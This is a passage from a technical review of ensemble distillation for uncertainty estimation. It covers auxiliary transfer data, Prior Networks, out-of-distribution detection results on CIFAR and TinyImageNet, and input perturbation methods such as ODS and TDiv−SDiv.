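Researchers can also use auxiliary data to train an uncertainty-aware network without an ensemble. The Dirichlet student is a Prior Network, a network that outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions. Researchers traditionally train a Prior Network on images they have already sorted into familiar and OOD. The target is a Dirichlet concentrated on the true class for familiar images, and a flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1, for OOD images.

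With ten classes, a flat Dirichlet has a total uncertainty of 2.303 nats, the maximum, and a knowledge uncertainty of 0.374 nats. Every image in the OOD set gets this target. Outlier exposure applies the same idea to an ordinary classifier, using the uniform distribution over the classes as the target for OOD images.

Both methods depend on the sorting. If someone collects unlabeled photographs from the web for a cat-and-dog classifier, some will show cats, and a flat target would train the network to be unsure about cats. An ensemble's members would agree on a clear photograph of a cat, so a distilled student would learn to be sure of it. Malinin and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, which accepts any unlabeled images on which the ensemble can make predictions.

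The drawback is that a distilled student learns only from the ensemble's predictions. If every member is confidently wrong about an OOD image, the student learns to reproduce those predictions, whereas training on a flat target would make it uncertain.

### Results on CIFAR and TinyImageNet

Malinin and colleagues tested both approaches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using ensembles of 100 VGG-16 networks. They chose VGG-16, a fairly simple convolutional design, to keep the analysis clean. They used CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data for the CIFAR-10 task and CIFAR-10 for the other two. The unfamiliar test images came from datasets that no model had trained on.

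The table gives the AUROC for detecting these images, using knowledge uncertainty for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students. For the single network and the mean students, it uses total uncertainty, the only kind they give. Each figure except the ensemble's is an average over three models.

| Task | Unfamiliar images | Single network | Ensemble | Mean student | Mean student with auxiliary data | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student with auxiliary data |
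|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.806 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| TinyImageNet | LSUN | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.688 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.753 |

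On both CIFAR tasks, auxiliary data helped the Dirichlet student every time. For CIFAR-100 against LSUN, the student kept 85% of the ensemble's advantage over a single network, up from 64% without the auxiliary data. For CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, it kept about two thirds, up from none. Accuracy barely changed, with error going from 27.9% to 28.0% for the CIFAR-100 student and from 7.3% to 6.9% for the CIFAR-10 student.

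Adding auxiliary data did not help on TinyImageNet. The Dirichlet student's AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.767 to 0.753, slightly more than the variation between runs. Its AUROC against LSUN did not change, but there was little to gain because the ensemble's was only 0.018 higher than a single network's.

On CIFAR-10, the mean student scored below a single network with or without auxiliary data, and the auxiliary data did not help. But on CIFAR-100, the auxiliary data raised the mean student's AUROC against LSUN from 0.738 to 0.806. Malinin and colleagues' histograms of total uncertainty show the same pattern. The mean students were too confident on OOD images, except for the CIFAR-100 student with auxiliary data, which matched its ensemble well.

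Calibration on ordinary test images did not improve reliably either. When the Dirichlet student also trained on the auxiliary images, its ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, no better than a single network's. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 4.9% to 5.6%, and on TinyImageNet it stayed at 7.2%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the members' predictions on auxiliary images do not follow a Dirichlet, so the student's own distribution becomes too wide. They also point out that these metrics cover only familiar images, and there is little reason to expect training on unfamiliar ones to help there. However, the mean student's ECE on CIFAR-100 did fall, from 8.2% to 1.9%.

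The Prior Networks trained on the same images, with flat targets for the auxiliary ones, and had uneven results. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 0.958 against both LSUN and TinyImageNet, higher than the ensemble's. On CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, it was only 0.727, well below the Dirichlet student's. Their ECE was 12.0% on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% on CIFAR-100. Malinin and colleagues blame the flat targets for making the CIFAR-100 network very underconfident, and acknowledge that CIFAR-10 was a poor choice of OOD data for it. The Dirichlet student trained on the same auxiliary images but was not harmed as much, because its targets for those images were the ensemble's predictions.

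### Two studies of students that match only the average

Two other groups reported gains from students that match only the ensemble's average prediction, which seems to conflict with the poor results of the mean students above. *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2019) divides OOD inputs into natural and unnatural ones. Natural OOD inputs occur in the world but belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a car given to a cat-and-dog classifier. Unnatural ones, such as images that an attacker has altered to fool the network, are very unlikely to occur on their own.

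Englesson and Azizpour used no second dataset. Most students already train on cropped and mirrored copies of the training images, but the target for each copy is usually the ensemble's prediction for the original. Malinin and colleagues did the same with their shifted and rotated copies. Englesson and Azizpour instead ran the ensemble on each altered copy, so the student learned how the members respond to images slightly different from those they had trained on. With 15-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this noticeably improved the students' predictions on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They also report that alterations too strong for ordinary training helped distillation.

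The ensemble needs more compute because it has to predict again for every new copy. In the example above, 200 passes through the transfer set would take 2 billion forward passes instead of 10 million.

Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a student to match the average of a ten-member ensemble on both its labeled training set and unlabeled images related to the task. They call this method G-distillation. The unlabeled images came from large public datasets, such as CelebA (celebrity faces) for a gender classifier and ImageNet for a cat-and-dog classifier. But they drew only about a quarter as many images from each dataset as there were in the training set.

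The unfamiliar images in the G-distillation tests still had correct labels. For example, the gender classifier was trained on people aged 18 to 59 and tested on younger and older people. On these people, G-distillation reduced NLL by 38% relative to a single uncalibrated network, compared with 33% for ordinary distillation. For unfamiliar breeds of cats and dogs, the reductions were 27% and 22%. G-distillation was also better on a third task and tied with ordinary distillation on the fourth.

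The gains look smaller when compared with temperature scaling, a simpler method that fits one number on held-out data. Temperature scaling reduced the NLL by 26% for the gender classifier and by 30% for the cat-and-dog classifier, where it beat both forms of distillation. On familiar breeds, G-distillation's NLL was 18% higher than the uncalibrated network's. Li and Hoiem conclude that neither kind of distillation consistently outperforms temperature scaling.

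Malinin and colleagues note that their CIFAR-10 results contradict these two papers and attribute this to very different setups. Several of the differences in setup could contribute to the contradiction.

The papers used different measures. Malinin and colleagues tested whether a student separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Li and Hoiem measured how good the predictions were on unfamiliar images that had a right answer, and a student can improve at this without getting better at telling the two kinds of image apart. Englesson and Azizpour compared histograms of the entropy on SVHN. A student's histogram can move closer to the ensemble's while its entropies on familiar images also change, so the histogram alone does not show how well the student separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

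The distillation temperature is another likely cause. Suppose there are two classes, and three of four members give the first a logit of 10 and the second 0, while the fourth member does the reverse. At T = 1, the ensemble's average probability for the first class is 0.75. At T = 2.5, it is 0.741, and a student that matches this exactly at T = 2.5 has logits 2.63 apart. When the student is then used at T = 1, as is usual, it gives the first class a probability of 0.93. A student that matches the softened targets perfectly is therefore much too confident wherever the members contradict each other, and adding more images of this kind would not fix it. Malinin and colleagues trained their mean students at 2.5, while Englesson and Azizpour used no temperature. This is consistent with the overconfident students on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't explain why the CIFAR-100 student with auxiliary data avoided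 the problem.

Training time may also have contributed. Englesson and Azizpour trained their students for about 2,500 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the CIFAR-10 students of Malinin and colleagues.

### How near the auxiliary data should lie

If the auxiliary images are too close to the training images, the members may agree on them almost as much as on the training set. If the images are too far away, the student learns how the ensemble behaves on inputs it will rarely see, and has to interpolate for everything in between. Malinin and colleagues tried only one auxiliary source per task, so their results don't show which distance works best.

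Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, offer some indirect evidence. They distilled a single ResNet-50 teacher using only images from other sources and measured the student's accuracy on the teacher's task. Their results show how much of a teacher's behavior a given set of images reveals, though they did not study ensembles or uncertainty.

| Images used for distillation | CIFAR-10 teacher | CIFAR-100 teacher | TinyImageNet teacher |
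|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own training set | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.98% | 73.98% | 18.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.56% | 78.35% | 20.69% |
| ImageNet classes outside the task | 94.69% | 76.66% | 59.44% |
| Photographs of food | 93.24% | 71.45% | 40.08% |
| Random noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% |

The figures are for ResNet-18 students, and they match the pattern in the ensemble experiments surprisingly well. Students distilled on CIFAR-100 images recovered nearly all of the CIFAR-10 teacher's performance, and students distilled on CIFAR-10 images recovered most of the CIFAR-100 teacher's. Auxiliary data helped the Dirichlet student on both of these tasks. It did not help on TinyImageNet, where students distilled on CIFAR-10 images recovered very little of the teacher's performance. ImageNet photographs of other classes would probably have worked better for TinyImageNet,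 though nobody in these studies tried them with an ensemble.

Frank and Davis trace much of the difference to how evenly the teacher spreads its predictions over the classes. They counted how often the teacher predicted each class on a set of images and divided the entropy of these counts by its maximum, so that 1 means perfectly even. The CIFAR-10 teacher scored 0.994 on the best substitute dataset and 0.116 on a collection of aircraft photographs. A teacher would score 0.116 if it put about 96% of the images in one class and spread the rest evenly. The student distilled on the aircraft photographs got 11.39% of the test images right, hardly better than guessing. When they altered these photographs to lie near the boundaries between the teacher's classes, the student's accuracy rose to 88.14%.

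They also recommend varied and visually complex images, and images near the teacher's decision boundaries. The images can be synthetic. A CIFAR-10 student trained on images full of abstract textures, drawn by small graphics programs, reached 94.02% accuracy.

Ensemble members can spread their predictions evenly and still agree on every image, so an even spread isn't enough to preserve disagreement. Anyone choosing auxiliary data should also measure disagreement, which only requires running the ensemble on a few thousand candidate images. A useful pool would probably contain images with low, medium and high disagreement, so that the student also learns where the members agree.

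Stronger teachers may be harder to distill this way. When Frank and Davis replaced the ResNet-50 teacher with ConvNeXt-T, a more accurate network pretrained on ImageNet, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 student distilled on food photographs fell from 93.24% to 56.43%. For another strong teacher, training the student three times as long on the computer-drawn images raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. Reproducing the gains that Malinin and colleagues found with VGG-16 may therefore require longer training or better auxiliary data with modern networks.

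### When the ensemble is confidently wrong

CIFAR-100 contains leopards, which a CIFAR-10 ensemble has not been trained on. If every member confidently classifies a leopard as a cat, the student's target for that image is a confident "cat" with almost no knowledge uncertainty. Training on it teaches the student to treat leopards as familiar. More such images would only strengthen the error, even though the student would match the ensemble very closely.

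The Prior Networks seem to have beaten the ensemble on CIFAR-10 because their flat targets contained uncertainty that the ensemble did not have. But flat targets don't guarantee better detection. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) compares several detection methods on a harder test, in which half of a dataset's classes are familiar and the other half are new. With CIFAR-10 split this way, an ordinary ensemble had an AUROC of 0.80, while a Prior Network and outlier exposure both had 0.82. With CIFAR-100, the ensemble had 0.78, the Prior Network 0.70 and outlier exposure 0.74.

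Țifrea and colleagues attribute the failures of ensembles on such inputs to too little disagreement among members, so they change the ensemble itself. They train each member further on the labeled data plus an unlabeled batch, giving every image in the batch the same arbitrary label and using a different label for each member. They stop training before the members learn the wrong labels for the familiar images in the batch, so the members still agree on familiar images but disagree on new ones. This raised the AUROC to 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100.

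In principle, one could distill a student from such an ensemble on the same batch. However, the method assumes that the batch already contains the kind of new input one wants to detect. It suits a hospital that looks for a new disease among the X-rays it collects every week, but is much less suitable for a system that must detect any kind of new input.

### Test images that resemble the auxiliary data

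Auxiliary data that resemble the test data can also distort the evaluation. Malinin and colleagues kept their test images out of training, but for TinyImageNet they used CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary data and CIFAR-100 as one of the test sets. These two datasets have different classes but contain the same kind of tiny photograph. The Prior Network scored a perfect 1.000 on CIFAR-100 but 0.595 on LSUN, where it did worse than a single network.

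The most likely explanation is that the Prior Network learned to recognize CIFAR images by their appearance, perhaps by their low resolution, and to be uncertain about them. If so, its perfect score reflects how similar CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are and is very weak evidence of how it would handle other unfamiliar images. The Dirichlet student did worse on this test when trained with the same CIFAR-10 images than without them. Its training didn't mark those images as unfamiliar, and it could learn only how much the ensemble disagreed about each one.

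Distillation is therefore less prone to this problem than training on flat targets, but the problem can still occur. If the members disagree strongly about most of the auxiliary images, the student can learn to associate the images' general look with disagreement. Testing on several datasets, at least one of them very different from the auxiliary data, would show whether this has happened. The CIFAR-100 results are reassuring because the auxiliary images were small photographs of objects and animals, yet the gain against LSUN's scenes was about as large as the gain against TinyImageNet.

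### Weighting images by the teachers' disagreement

In a large unlabeled pool, the members may agree on most inputs, so the few that show disagreement have little influence on the student. One remedy is to give them more weight. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unified and Effective Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, multiply the distillation loss on each unlabeled input by

1 + λD,

where D is the mean pairwise KL divergence between the teachers' predictions on that input, and λ is a constant, which they set to 10 or 15. They argue that if the teachers agree on an input, they are all right or all wrong, and the ensemble has nothing to add to any one of them. Where they disagree, averaging helps, so the student should follow the ensemble more closely.

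Nam and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.022 on training images and 0.225 on test images. With λ = 10, inputs with these divergences get weights of 1.22 and 3.25. Two members that predict (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) would give an input a weight of about 70, and a few such inputs could dominate training. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy falls if λ is too high, which they attribute to the unlabeled loss outweighing the labeled one.

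They tested the method on four language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using five teachers with the same architecture as the student. They trained the teachers on half of each training set and used the other half, without its labels, as the unlabeled data. On the sentence-pair task MNLI, a single BERT model (an early language model) was 82.9% accurate and the ensemble was 84.3% accurate. Distilling on the labeled half gave 83.3%, distilling on the unlabeled half gave 83.7%, and the full method gave 84.1%. Of the weightings they tried, weighting by disagreement contributed the most.

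This is good evidence that inputs on which the teachers disagree help improve accuracy. It doesn't show that weighting preserves the disagreement, because the student still matches only the average prediction. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure OOD detection or calibration, and their unlabeled data came from the same source as the labeled data, so the experiment doesn't test inputs from other sources.

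The same weight could multiply the loss of a Dirichlet student, which would fit the purpose better because that student's targets contain the ensemble's spread. But if inputs with high disagreement get far more weight than inputs with agreement, the student may become too uncertain in general, and Dirichlet students already tend to overestimate the ensemble's spread on unfamiliar images.

### Transfer inputs for language models

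A language model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each input is a question plus the answer written so far. Even a small set of questions therefore provides many transfer inputs, and the choice of answers matters as much as the choice of questions.

In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, four times each. To get an ensemble without training several such models, they added random noise to the teacher's weights three times. The students were six models with 3 billion parameters each. The students' disagreement with one another, plus the KL divergence between their averaged prediction and the teacher's, estimates the knowledge uncertainty at each token.

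To keep the students different from one another, Park and colleagues divided the GSM8K data into separate parts and trained different students on different parts, without adding questions from other subjects to the transfer set. The resulting uncertainty estimates had a root mean square error of 0.204, compared with 0.327 for untrained students and 0.317 for students that all trained on the full data.

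Park and colleagues credit the division of the data for this, but their comparison doesn't establish it. The students that trained on the full data also started from weights with added noise, while the best students did not. When they combined the noise with separate parts of the data, the error was 0.314, almost the same as with the noise alone. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from leaving out the noise. Spreading the students over one, two or three parts also made hardly any difference, with errors of 0.205, 0.204 and 0.202.

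The students' token uncertainties had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the teacher's in all three versions, compared with 0.88 for untrained students. As with the CIFAR students, the order of the uncertainties was easier to preserve than their size.

Park and colleagues then used the estimates to detect wrong answers to GSM8K questions. The trained students had an AUROC of 0.784 and the untrained ones 0.785, so distillation did not improve detection, though it reduced the ECE from 0.076 to 0.058. All of these tests used the same kind of math problem as the transfer set. An experiment closer to the image experiments would add law or medicine questions to the transfer set and test whether the students become as uncertain as the teacher on subjects that neither the math questions nor the added ones cover.

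## Perturbing inputs to make the teachers disagree

Suitable unlabeled images are often hard to find, and the members may agree confidently on the ones that are available. Another approach needs no new images. It slightly changes the pixel values of each training image so that the members' predictions differ more. The student then learns to match each member's prediction on the changed image.

The perturbation has to be large enough to make the ensemble members disagree but small enough that their predictions are still meaningful. Its direction matters even more than its size, because very few directions change the members' predictions much.

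### Gaussian noise and output diversified sampling

The simplest shift is random noise. Let x be the image, written as a list of D numbers, and x̃ the shifted image. Then

x̃ = x + γz,

where each entry of z is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and γ sets the strength. The noise costs almost nothing to compute, but its direction has nothing to do with the teachers.

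Output diversified sampling (ODS) takes its direction from a teacher. Tashiro, Song and Ermon designed it in 2020 for adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a network, and Nam and colleagues adapted it to distillation in 2021. For each image, they pick one ensemble member r at random and draw a list w of weights, one per class, each uniform between −1 and 1. The shift is

ε = ∇ₓ(w · pᵣ(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w · pᵣ(x))‖,  x̃ = x + ηε,

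where pᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities that member r gives at the distillation temperature. The gradient ∇ₓ points in the direction in which the weighted sum of probabilities rises fastest. Dividing by its length leaves a direction of length 1, and η sets the size of the step. If w is 0.9 for "dog" and −0.7 for "cat", the step tends to raise member r's probability for "dog" and lower it for "cat". The next time the same image comes up, a new w sends it in a new direction.

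ConfODS, a variant from the same paper, also multiplies the step by the member's highest probability:

x̃ = x + η · maxₖ pᵣ,ₖ(x) · ε.

An image that member r classifies with 98% confidence moves almost the full step, while one it classifies with 40% confidence moves less than half of it. This makes sense because the members usually agree most on the images they classify with high confidence.

The student is a BatchEnsemble with one subnetwork sₘ for each member. All members and all subnetworks receive the same shifted image, and the loss is

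L = Σₘ [ (1 − α) H(y, sₘ(x)) + α T² H(pₘ(x̃), sₘ(x̃)) ],

where H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ is the cross-entropy, y puts probability 1 on the true class, and the factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Nam and colleagues set α to 0.9. The true label applies only to the original image, so the student never learns that a shifted image certainly belongs to its old class.

### One step with two teachers

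A small example shows how such a step can reveal disagreement. Take two classes, inputs with two coordinates, and two teachers A and B that give class 1 the probabilities

a(x) = σ(4x₁ + 2x₂) and b(x) = σ(4x₁ − 2x₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the training point (1, 0), both logits are 4 and both teachers give 0.982. A student that trains on this point sees perfect agreement.

Suppose ODS picks teacher A. Its gradient points along (4, 2), which is (0.894, 0.447) when normalized to length 1. With two classes, the weighted sum is w₁a + w₂(1 − a) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)a, so the random weights determine only whether the step goes along A's gradient or against it, each with probability 1/2.

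A unit step against the gradient moves the input to (0.106, −0.447). There A gives 0.384 and B gives 0.789, so the teachers predict different classes, and their knowledge uncertainty rises from 0 to 0.087 nats. The opposite step moves the input to (1.894, 0.447), where A gives 0.9998 and B gives 0.9987. This point is deeper in class 1, so the student again gets almost no disagreement to learn from.

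So half of the ODS steps in this example are wasted. Real classifiers have more classes and therefore more possible directions, but many steps probably still push an image further into the class it already belongs to.

The useful step works by changing both coordinates. The change in the first lowers both logits by 3.58, which brings both teachers down from near-certainty. The change in the second lowers A's logit by a further 0.89 and raises B's by 0.89, which separates them. The second change alone would have little effect, because a difference between two large logits barely changes the probabilities. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, −0.447), for example, gives 0.957 for A and 0.993 for B.

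### Matching the teachers' slopes

A network's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier it has 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 entries. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) that distilling on inputs with added noise is equivalent to making the student match the teacher's Jacobian as well as its outputs.

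We can see why with a squared error on a single output. Let t(x) be the teacher's output, s(x) the student's, and d(x) = t(x) − s(x) the gap between them. For a small random shift ε with mean zero,

E[d(x + ε)²] ≈ d(x)² + E[(ε · ∇d(x))²].

The approximation leaves out a curvature term that is zero when the student matches the teacher at x. If ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ, the last term equals γ²‖∇t(x) − ∇s(x)‖². Minimizing the loss therefore pulls both the student's output and its slope at x toward the teacher's.

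The teachers' gradients can differ even where their outputs agree. In the example, both teachers give 0.982 at (1, 0), but their gradients there are (0.071, 0.035) and (0.071, −0.035). If each of the student's subnetworks matches its own teacher's gradient, the subnetworks' outputs will diverge along the second coordinate as the teachers' do.

The student can in principle learn these slopes from Gaussian noise, but in high dimensions it does so very slowly. Noise of strength γ has a length of about γ√D, and only about γ of that lies along any particular direction. For a CIFAR image, √D is about 55, so to first order the noise typically changes a teacher's output 55 times less than an equally long step along the gradient would. Having several teachers and classes helps only slightly. A ten-class teacher has at most nine independent gradients, because its probabilities add up to 1. To first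 order, four such teachers therefore respond to at most 36 of the 3,072 input directions, which contain about 1.2% of the noise's squared length.

Nam and colleagues give a related reason. Photographs probably occupy a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible images, so a random direction nearly always leads off that surface, and they expect such noise to be uninformative. ODS instead uses the teacher's Jacobian to choose the direction, and they conjecture that it therefore needs far fewer samples to transfer the same information.

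They tested this in three ways on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise on the training images left the members' disagreement as low as before, while ODS raised it drastically. They also compared the Jacobians of students and teachers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Students distilled with ODS matched their teachers' Jacobians better than ordinary distilled students did, while Gaussian noise gave no significant improvement. Finally, they computed the part of the training gradient that comes from the perturbation and compared its average with its variation over many draws. With ODS, the average was larger relative to the variation.

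The Jacobian reading has limits. ODS tests the student's slope only along directions that matter to a teacher, so the student could have a wrong slope in some other direction without being penalized. The reading also holds only for small steps. In the two-teacher example, the slope at (1, 0) predicts that a unit step against A's gradient would lower A's probability by 0.08, to about 0.90, but the probability actually falls to 0.384. A perturbation large enough to make confident members disagree may well be too large for the approximation. In that case, the student learns more about the teachers' predictions at the new point than about their slopes at the old one.

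### Using one teacher's gradient for all of them

ODS computes a gradient for only one member per image, which saves time but raises the question of why the other members should respond. Nam and colleagues assume that the members' gradients are related. If ∇p₁ ≈ R∇p₂ for some matrix R, then

w · ∇p₁ ≈ (Rᵀw) · ∇p₂.

A step computed from member 1 with weights w is then also an ODS step for member 2, with weights Rᵀw. The step moves the two members' predictions toward different mixtures of classes, so the members disagree.

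The assumption needs to hold only partly. If all members had identical gradients at a point where they agree, a small step would change their predictions together and reveal no disagreement. If the gradients were unrelated, the step would change only the chosen member's prediction. Nam and colleagues argue that the shifted image would then act as an adversarial example, on which the teachers disagree completely and teach the student little that is useful. In the two-teacher example, the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Their shared part lowers both teachers' confidence from near-certainty, and the rest makes their predictions differ.

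To test the assumption, Nam and colleagues trained an extra network the same way as the ensemble members, left it out of the ensemble, and computed the ODS steps from it. These steps still made the members disagree more than Gaussian noise did. A student distilled with them also matched the members' Jacobians significantly better than the baselines did. This is decent evidence that the assumption holds when the members share an architecture and a training recipe, but an ensemble of different architectures might behave differently.

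### Results with ODS on ordinary test images

The main CIFAR-100 experiment distills four WideResNet-28x10 networks into a BatchEnsemble with a quarter of their combined parameters. The table gives results on ordinary test images after temperature scaling.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Deep-ensemble-equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 82.52% | 0.661 | 0.022 | – |
| BatchEnsemble without distillation | 80.34% | 0.755 | 0.027 | 1.45 |
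| Plain distillation | 80.51% | 0.744 | 0.021 | 1.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.39% | 0.761 | 0.022 | 1.38 |
| ODS | 81.88% | 0.674 | 0.026 | 3.30 |
| ConfODS | 81.85% | 0.672 | 0.024 | 3.33 |

The deep-ensemble-equivalent score is the smallest number of independently trained networks whose ensemble has an NLL at least as low as the student's. It can be fractional because it interpolates between whole numbers. If one network had an NLL of 0.88 and an ensemble of two had 0.77, a student with 0.825 would score 1.5.

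By this measure, plain distillation produced a student equivalent to about one and a half networks, and ODS produced one equivalent to more than three. ODS closed 84% of the gap in NLL between the plain student and the ensemble, while Gaussian noise made the student slightly worse.

The score exaggerates small differences between models with high scores, because each additional network improves an ensemble less than the one before. The ODS student scored 3.30, with a standard deviation of 0.77 over three runs. Its NLL varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.016 compared with an improvement of 0.070.

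Nam and colleagues' own table doesn't support their claim that ODS significantly outperforms the baselines on every metric. On CIFAR-100, the ECE after scaling was 0.026 with ODS and 0.021 with plain distillation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.89% with ODS and 93.98% without it. There was no measurable difference between ConfODS and ODS on either dataset.

The gains on CIFAR-10 were also smaller. With four ResNet-32 members, the NLL after scaling fell from 0.188 to 0.181, compared with 0.167 for the ensemble. With eight members, it fell from 0.182 to 0.175, compared with 0.157 for the ensemble.

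ODS also helped when the student was much smaller than the teachers. For a CIFAR-100 student with a sixteenth of the ensemble's parameters, it lowered the NLL from 0.804 to 0.742. In a single run, it also lowered the NLL from 0.720 to 0.692 for a different kind of student, which processes several images at once through one shared network and has no separate weights for its subnetworks.

These figures describe the students' averaged predictions, so they measure preserved disagreement only indirectly. On CIFAR-10, the ODS student still had only about a tenth of the ensemble's disagreement. The BatchEnsemble design may be the cause. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that in an experiment with MNIST handwritten digits, four BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed on familiar, shifted or OOD inputs, while the members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially. Better inputs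 can improve such a student's average prediction without making its members disagree much.

### Looking for the inputs where the student falls short

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, raised two objections to ODS. First, the members' gradients are not always related as ODS assumes, so a step computed from one member may not make the others disagree. Second, ODS ignores the student, so it may needlessly perturb images on which the student's subnetworks already differ, or change the student in unintended ways.

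Their replacement follows the gradient of the disagreement itself. For a random pair of members i and j, they define

TDiv(x) = KL(pᵢ(x) ‖ pⱼ(x)) and SDiv(x) = KL(sᵢ(x) ‖ sⱼ(x)),

which are the teachers' diversity and the student's diversity, and shift the image by

x̃ = x + η ∇ₓ(TDiv(x) − SDiv(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(TDiv(x) − SDiv(x))‖.

The step perturbs inputs toward points where the teachers disagree but the student's subnetworks still agree, because that is where the student has the most disagreement left to learn. The second term also makes the perturbation adapt as the subnetworks change during training.

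In the two-teacher example, the gradient of TDiv is zero at (1, 0), because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the teachers agree exactly. Real networks always differ a little. At (1, 0.1), teacher A gives 0.985 and teacher B gives 0.978. A unit step along the gradient leads to a point where A gives 0.995 and B about 0.74, and both still predict class 1. Swapping the order of the teachers gives nearly the same result. TDiv also avoids the random choice that sends half of ODS's steps the wrong way.

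In practice, Nam and colleagues found that training was more stable if they treated pᵢ as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of TDiv then becomes

∇ₓTDiv(x) = −Σₖ (pᵢ,ₖ / pⱼ,ₖ) ∇ₓpⱼ,ₖ(x).

This is the ODS gradient for member j, with −pᵢ,ₖ / pⱼ,ₖ in place of the random weight wₖ. The weights now come from comparing two members, and the step lowers member j's probability for the classes that member i favors more strongly. However, the simplification brings back some of the waste. Starting from (1, 0.1) in the example, a step that moves B away from A gives 0.820 and 0.338. A step that moves A away from B only makes A more certain, and both teachers end up near 1.

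Nam and colleagues found that, during training on CIFAR-100, their method raised the teachers' disagreement and lowered the student's, as intended. The effect on the student was strong at first but faded, and they suggest that by then the subnetworks already differed on a wide range of inputs. ConfODS also raised the teachers' disagreement, but had no significant effect on the student's.

### How much of the gain survives temperature scaling

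The 2022 experiments use a new student, LatentBE. It trains like a BatchEnsemble, with one subnetwork per teacher, but after training it averages the subnetworks' small private factors into a single set of weights. Starting all the factors at 1 and pulling them back toward 1 during training keeps the subnetworks similar enough to average. The final student is an ordinary network that takes 0.107 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.288 for a BatchEnsemble of four.

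The table shows how LatentBE students did on CIFAR-100 with four teachers of the smaller type WideResNet-28x4.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling | ECE before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 81.37% | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.031 |
| Single network without distillation | 77.93% | 0.893 | 0.882 | 0.060 |
| Student without perturbation | 79.46% | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.124 |
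| ConfODS | 79.27% | 0.955 | 0.840 | 0.115 |
| TDiv alone | 79.40% | 0.861 | 0.819 | 0.084 |
| TDiv−SDiv | 80.02% | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.067 |

Before scaling, ConfODS lowered the student's NLL from 0.993 to 0.955. After scaling, the gain disappeared, with an NLL of 0.840 for ConfODS and 0.837 without perturbation. With only two teachers, ConfODS was worse after scaling, at 0.873 against 0.848.

The comparison with the single network helps explain this. Before temperature scaling, the student distilled without perturbation was more accurate than a single network trained without a teacher, but it had a higher NLL. It was badly overconfident, possibly because Nam and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 4 here, which can have this effect, as the earlier example with four members showed. ConfODS probably reduced this overconfidence a little, and temperature scaling can do the same by adjusting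 one number.

TDiv−SDiv fared better. Scaling shrank its NLL advantage over the student without perturbation to about a third, from 0.201 to 0.065. TDiv−SDiv was also the only perturbation to raise accuracy. TDiv alone improved NLL by 0.018 after scaling, so most of TDiv−SDiv's improvement came from taking the student into account. In the same paper, one network has an NLL of 0.878 after scaling and an ensemble of two has 0.768. The student without perturbation therefore performs about as well as 1.4 networks, and the TDiv−SDiv student almost as well as 2.

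The ODS gains from the 2021 experiments did not vanish after scaling. With the large WideResNet-28x10 networks, distilled at temperature 1, ODS lowered the NLL by 0.123 before scaling and by 0.070 after it. On CIFAR-10, distilled at temperature 4, the gain shrank from 0.046 to 0.007. The distillation temperature may account for part of this difference, but the networks and datasets also differ, and neither paper separates these causes.

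The 2022 results on CIFAR-10 are more favorable to ConfODS. With four teachers, the NLL after scaling was 0.194 without perturbation, 0.186 with ConfODS and 0.181 with TDiv−SDiv. With eight teachers, ConfODS and TDiv−SDiv were nearly equal, at 0.179 and 0.178. For a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, ConfODS made almost no difference (1.313 against 1.312), while TDiv−SDiv reached 1.290, compared with 1.272 for the ensemble.

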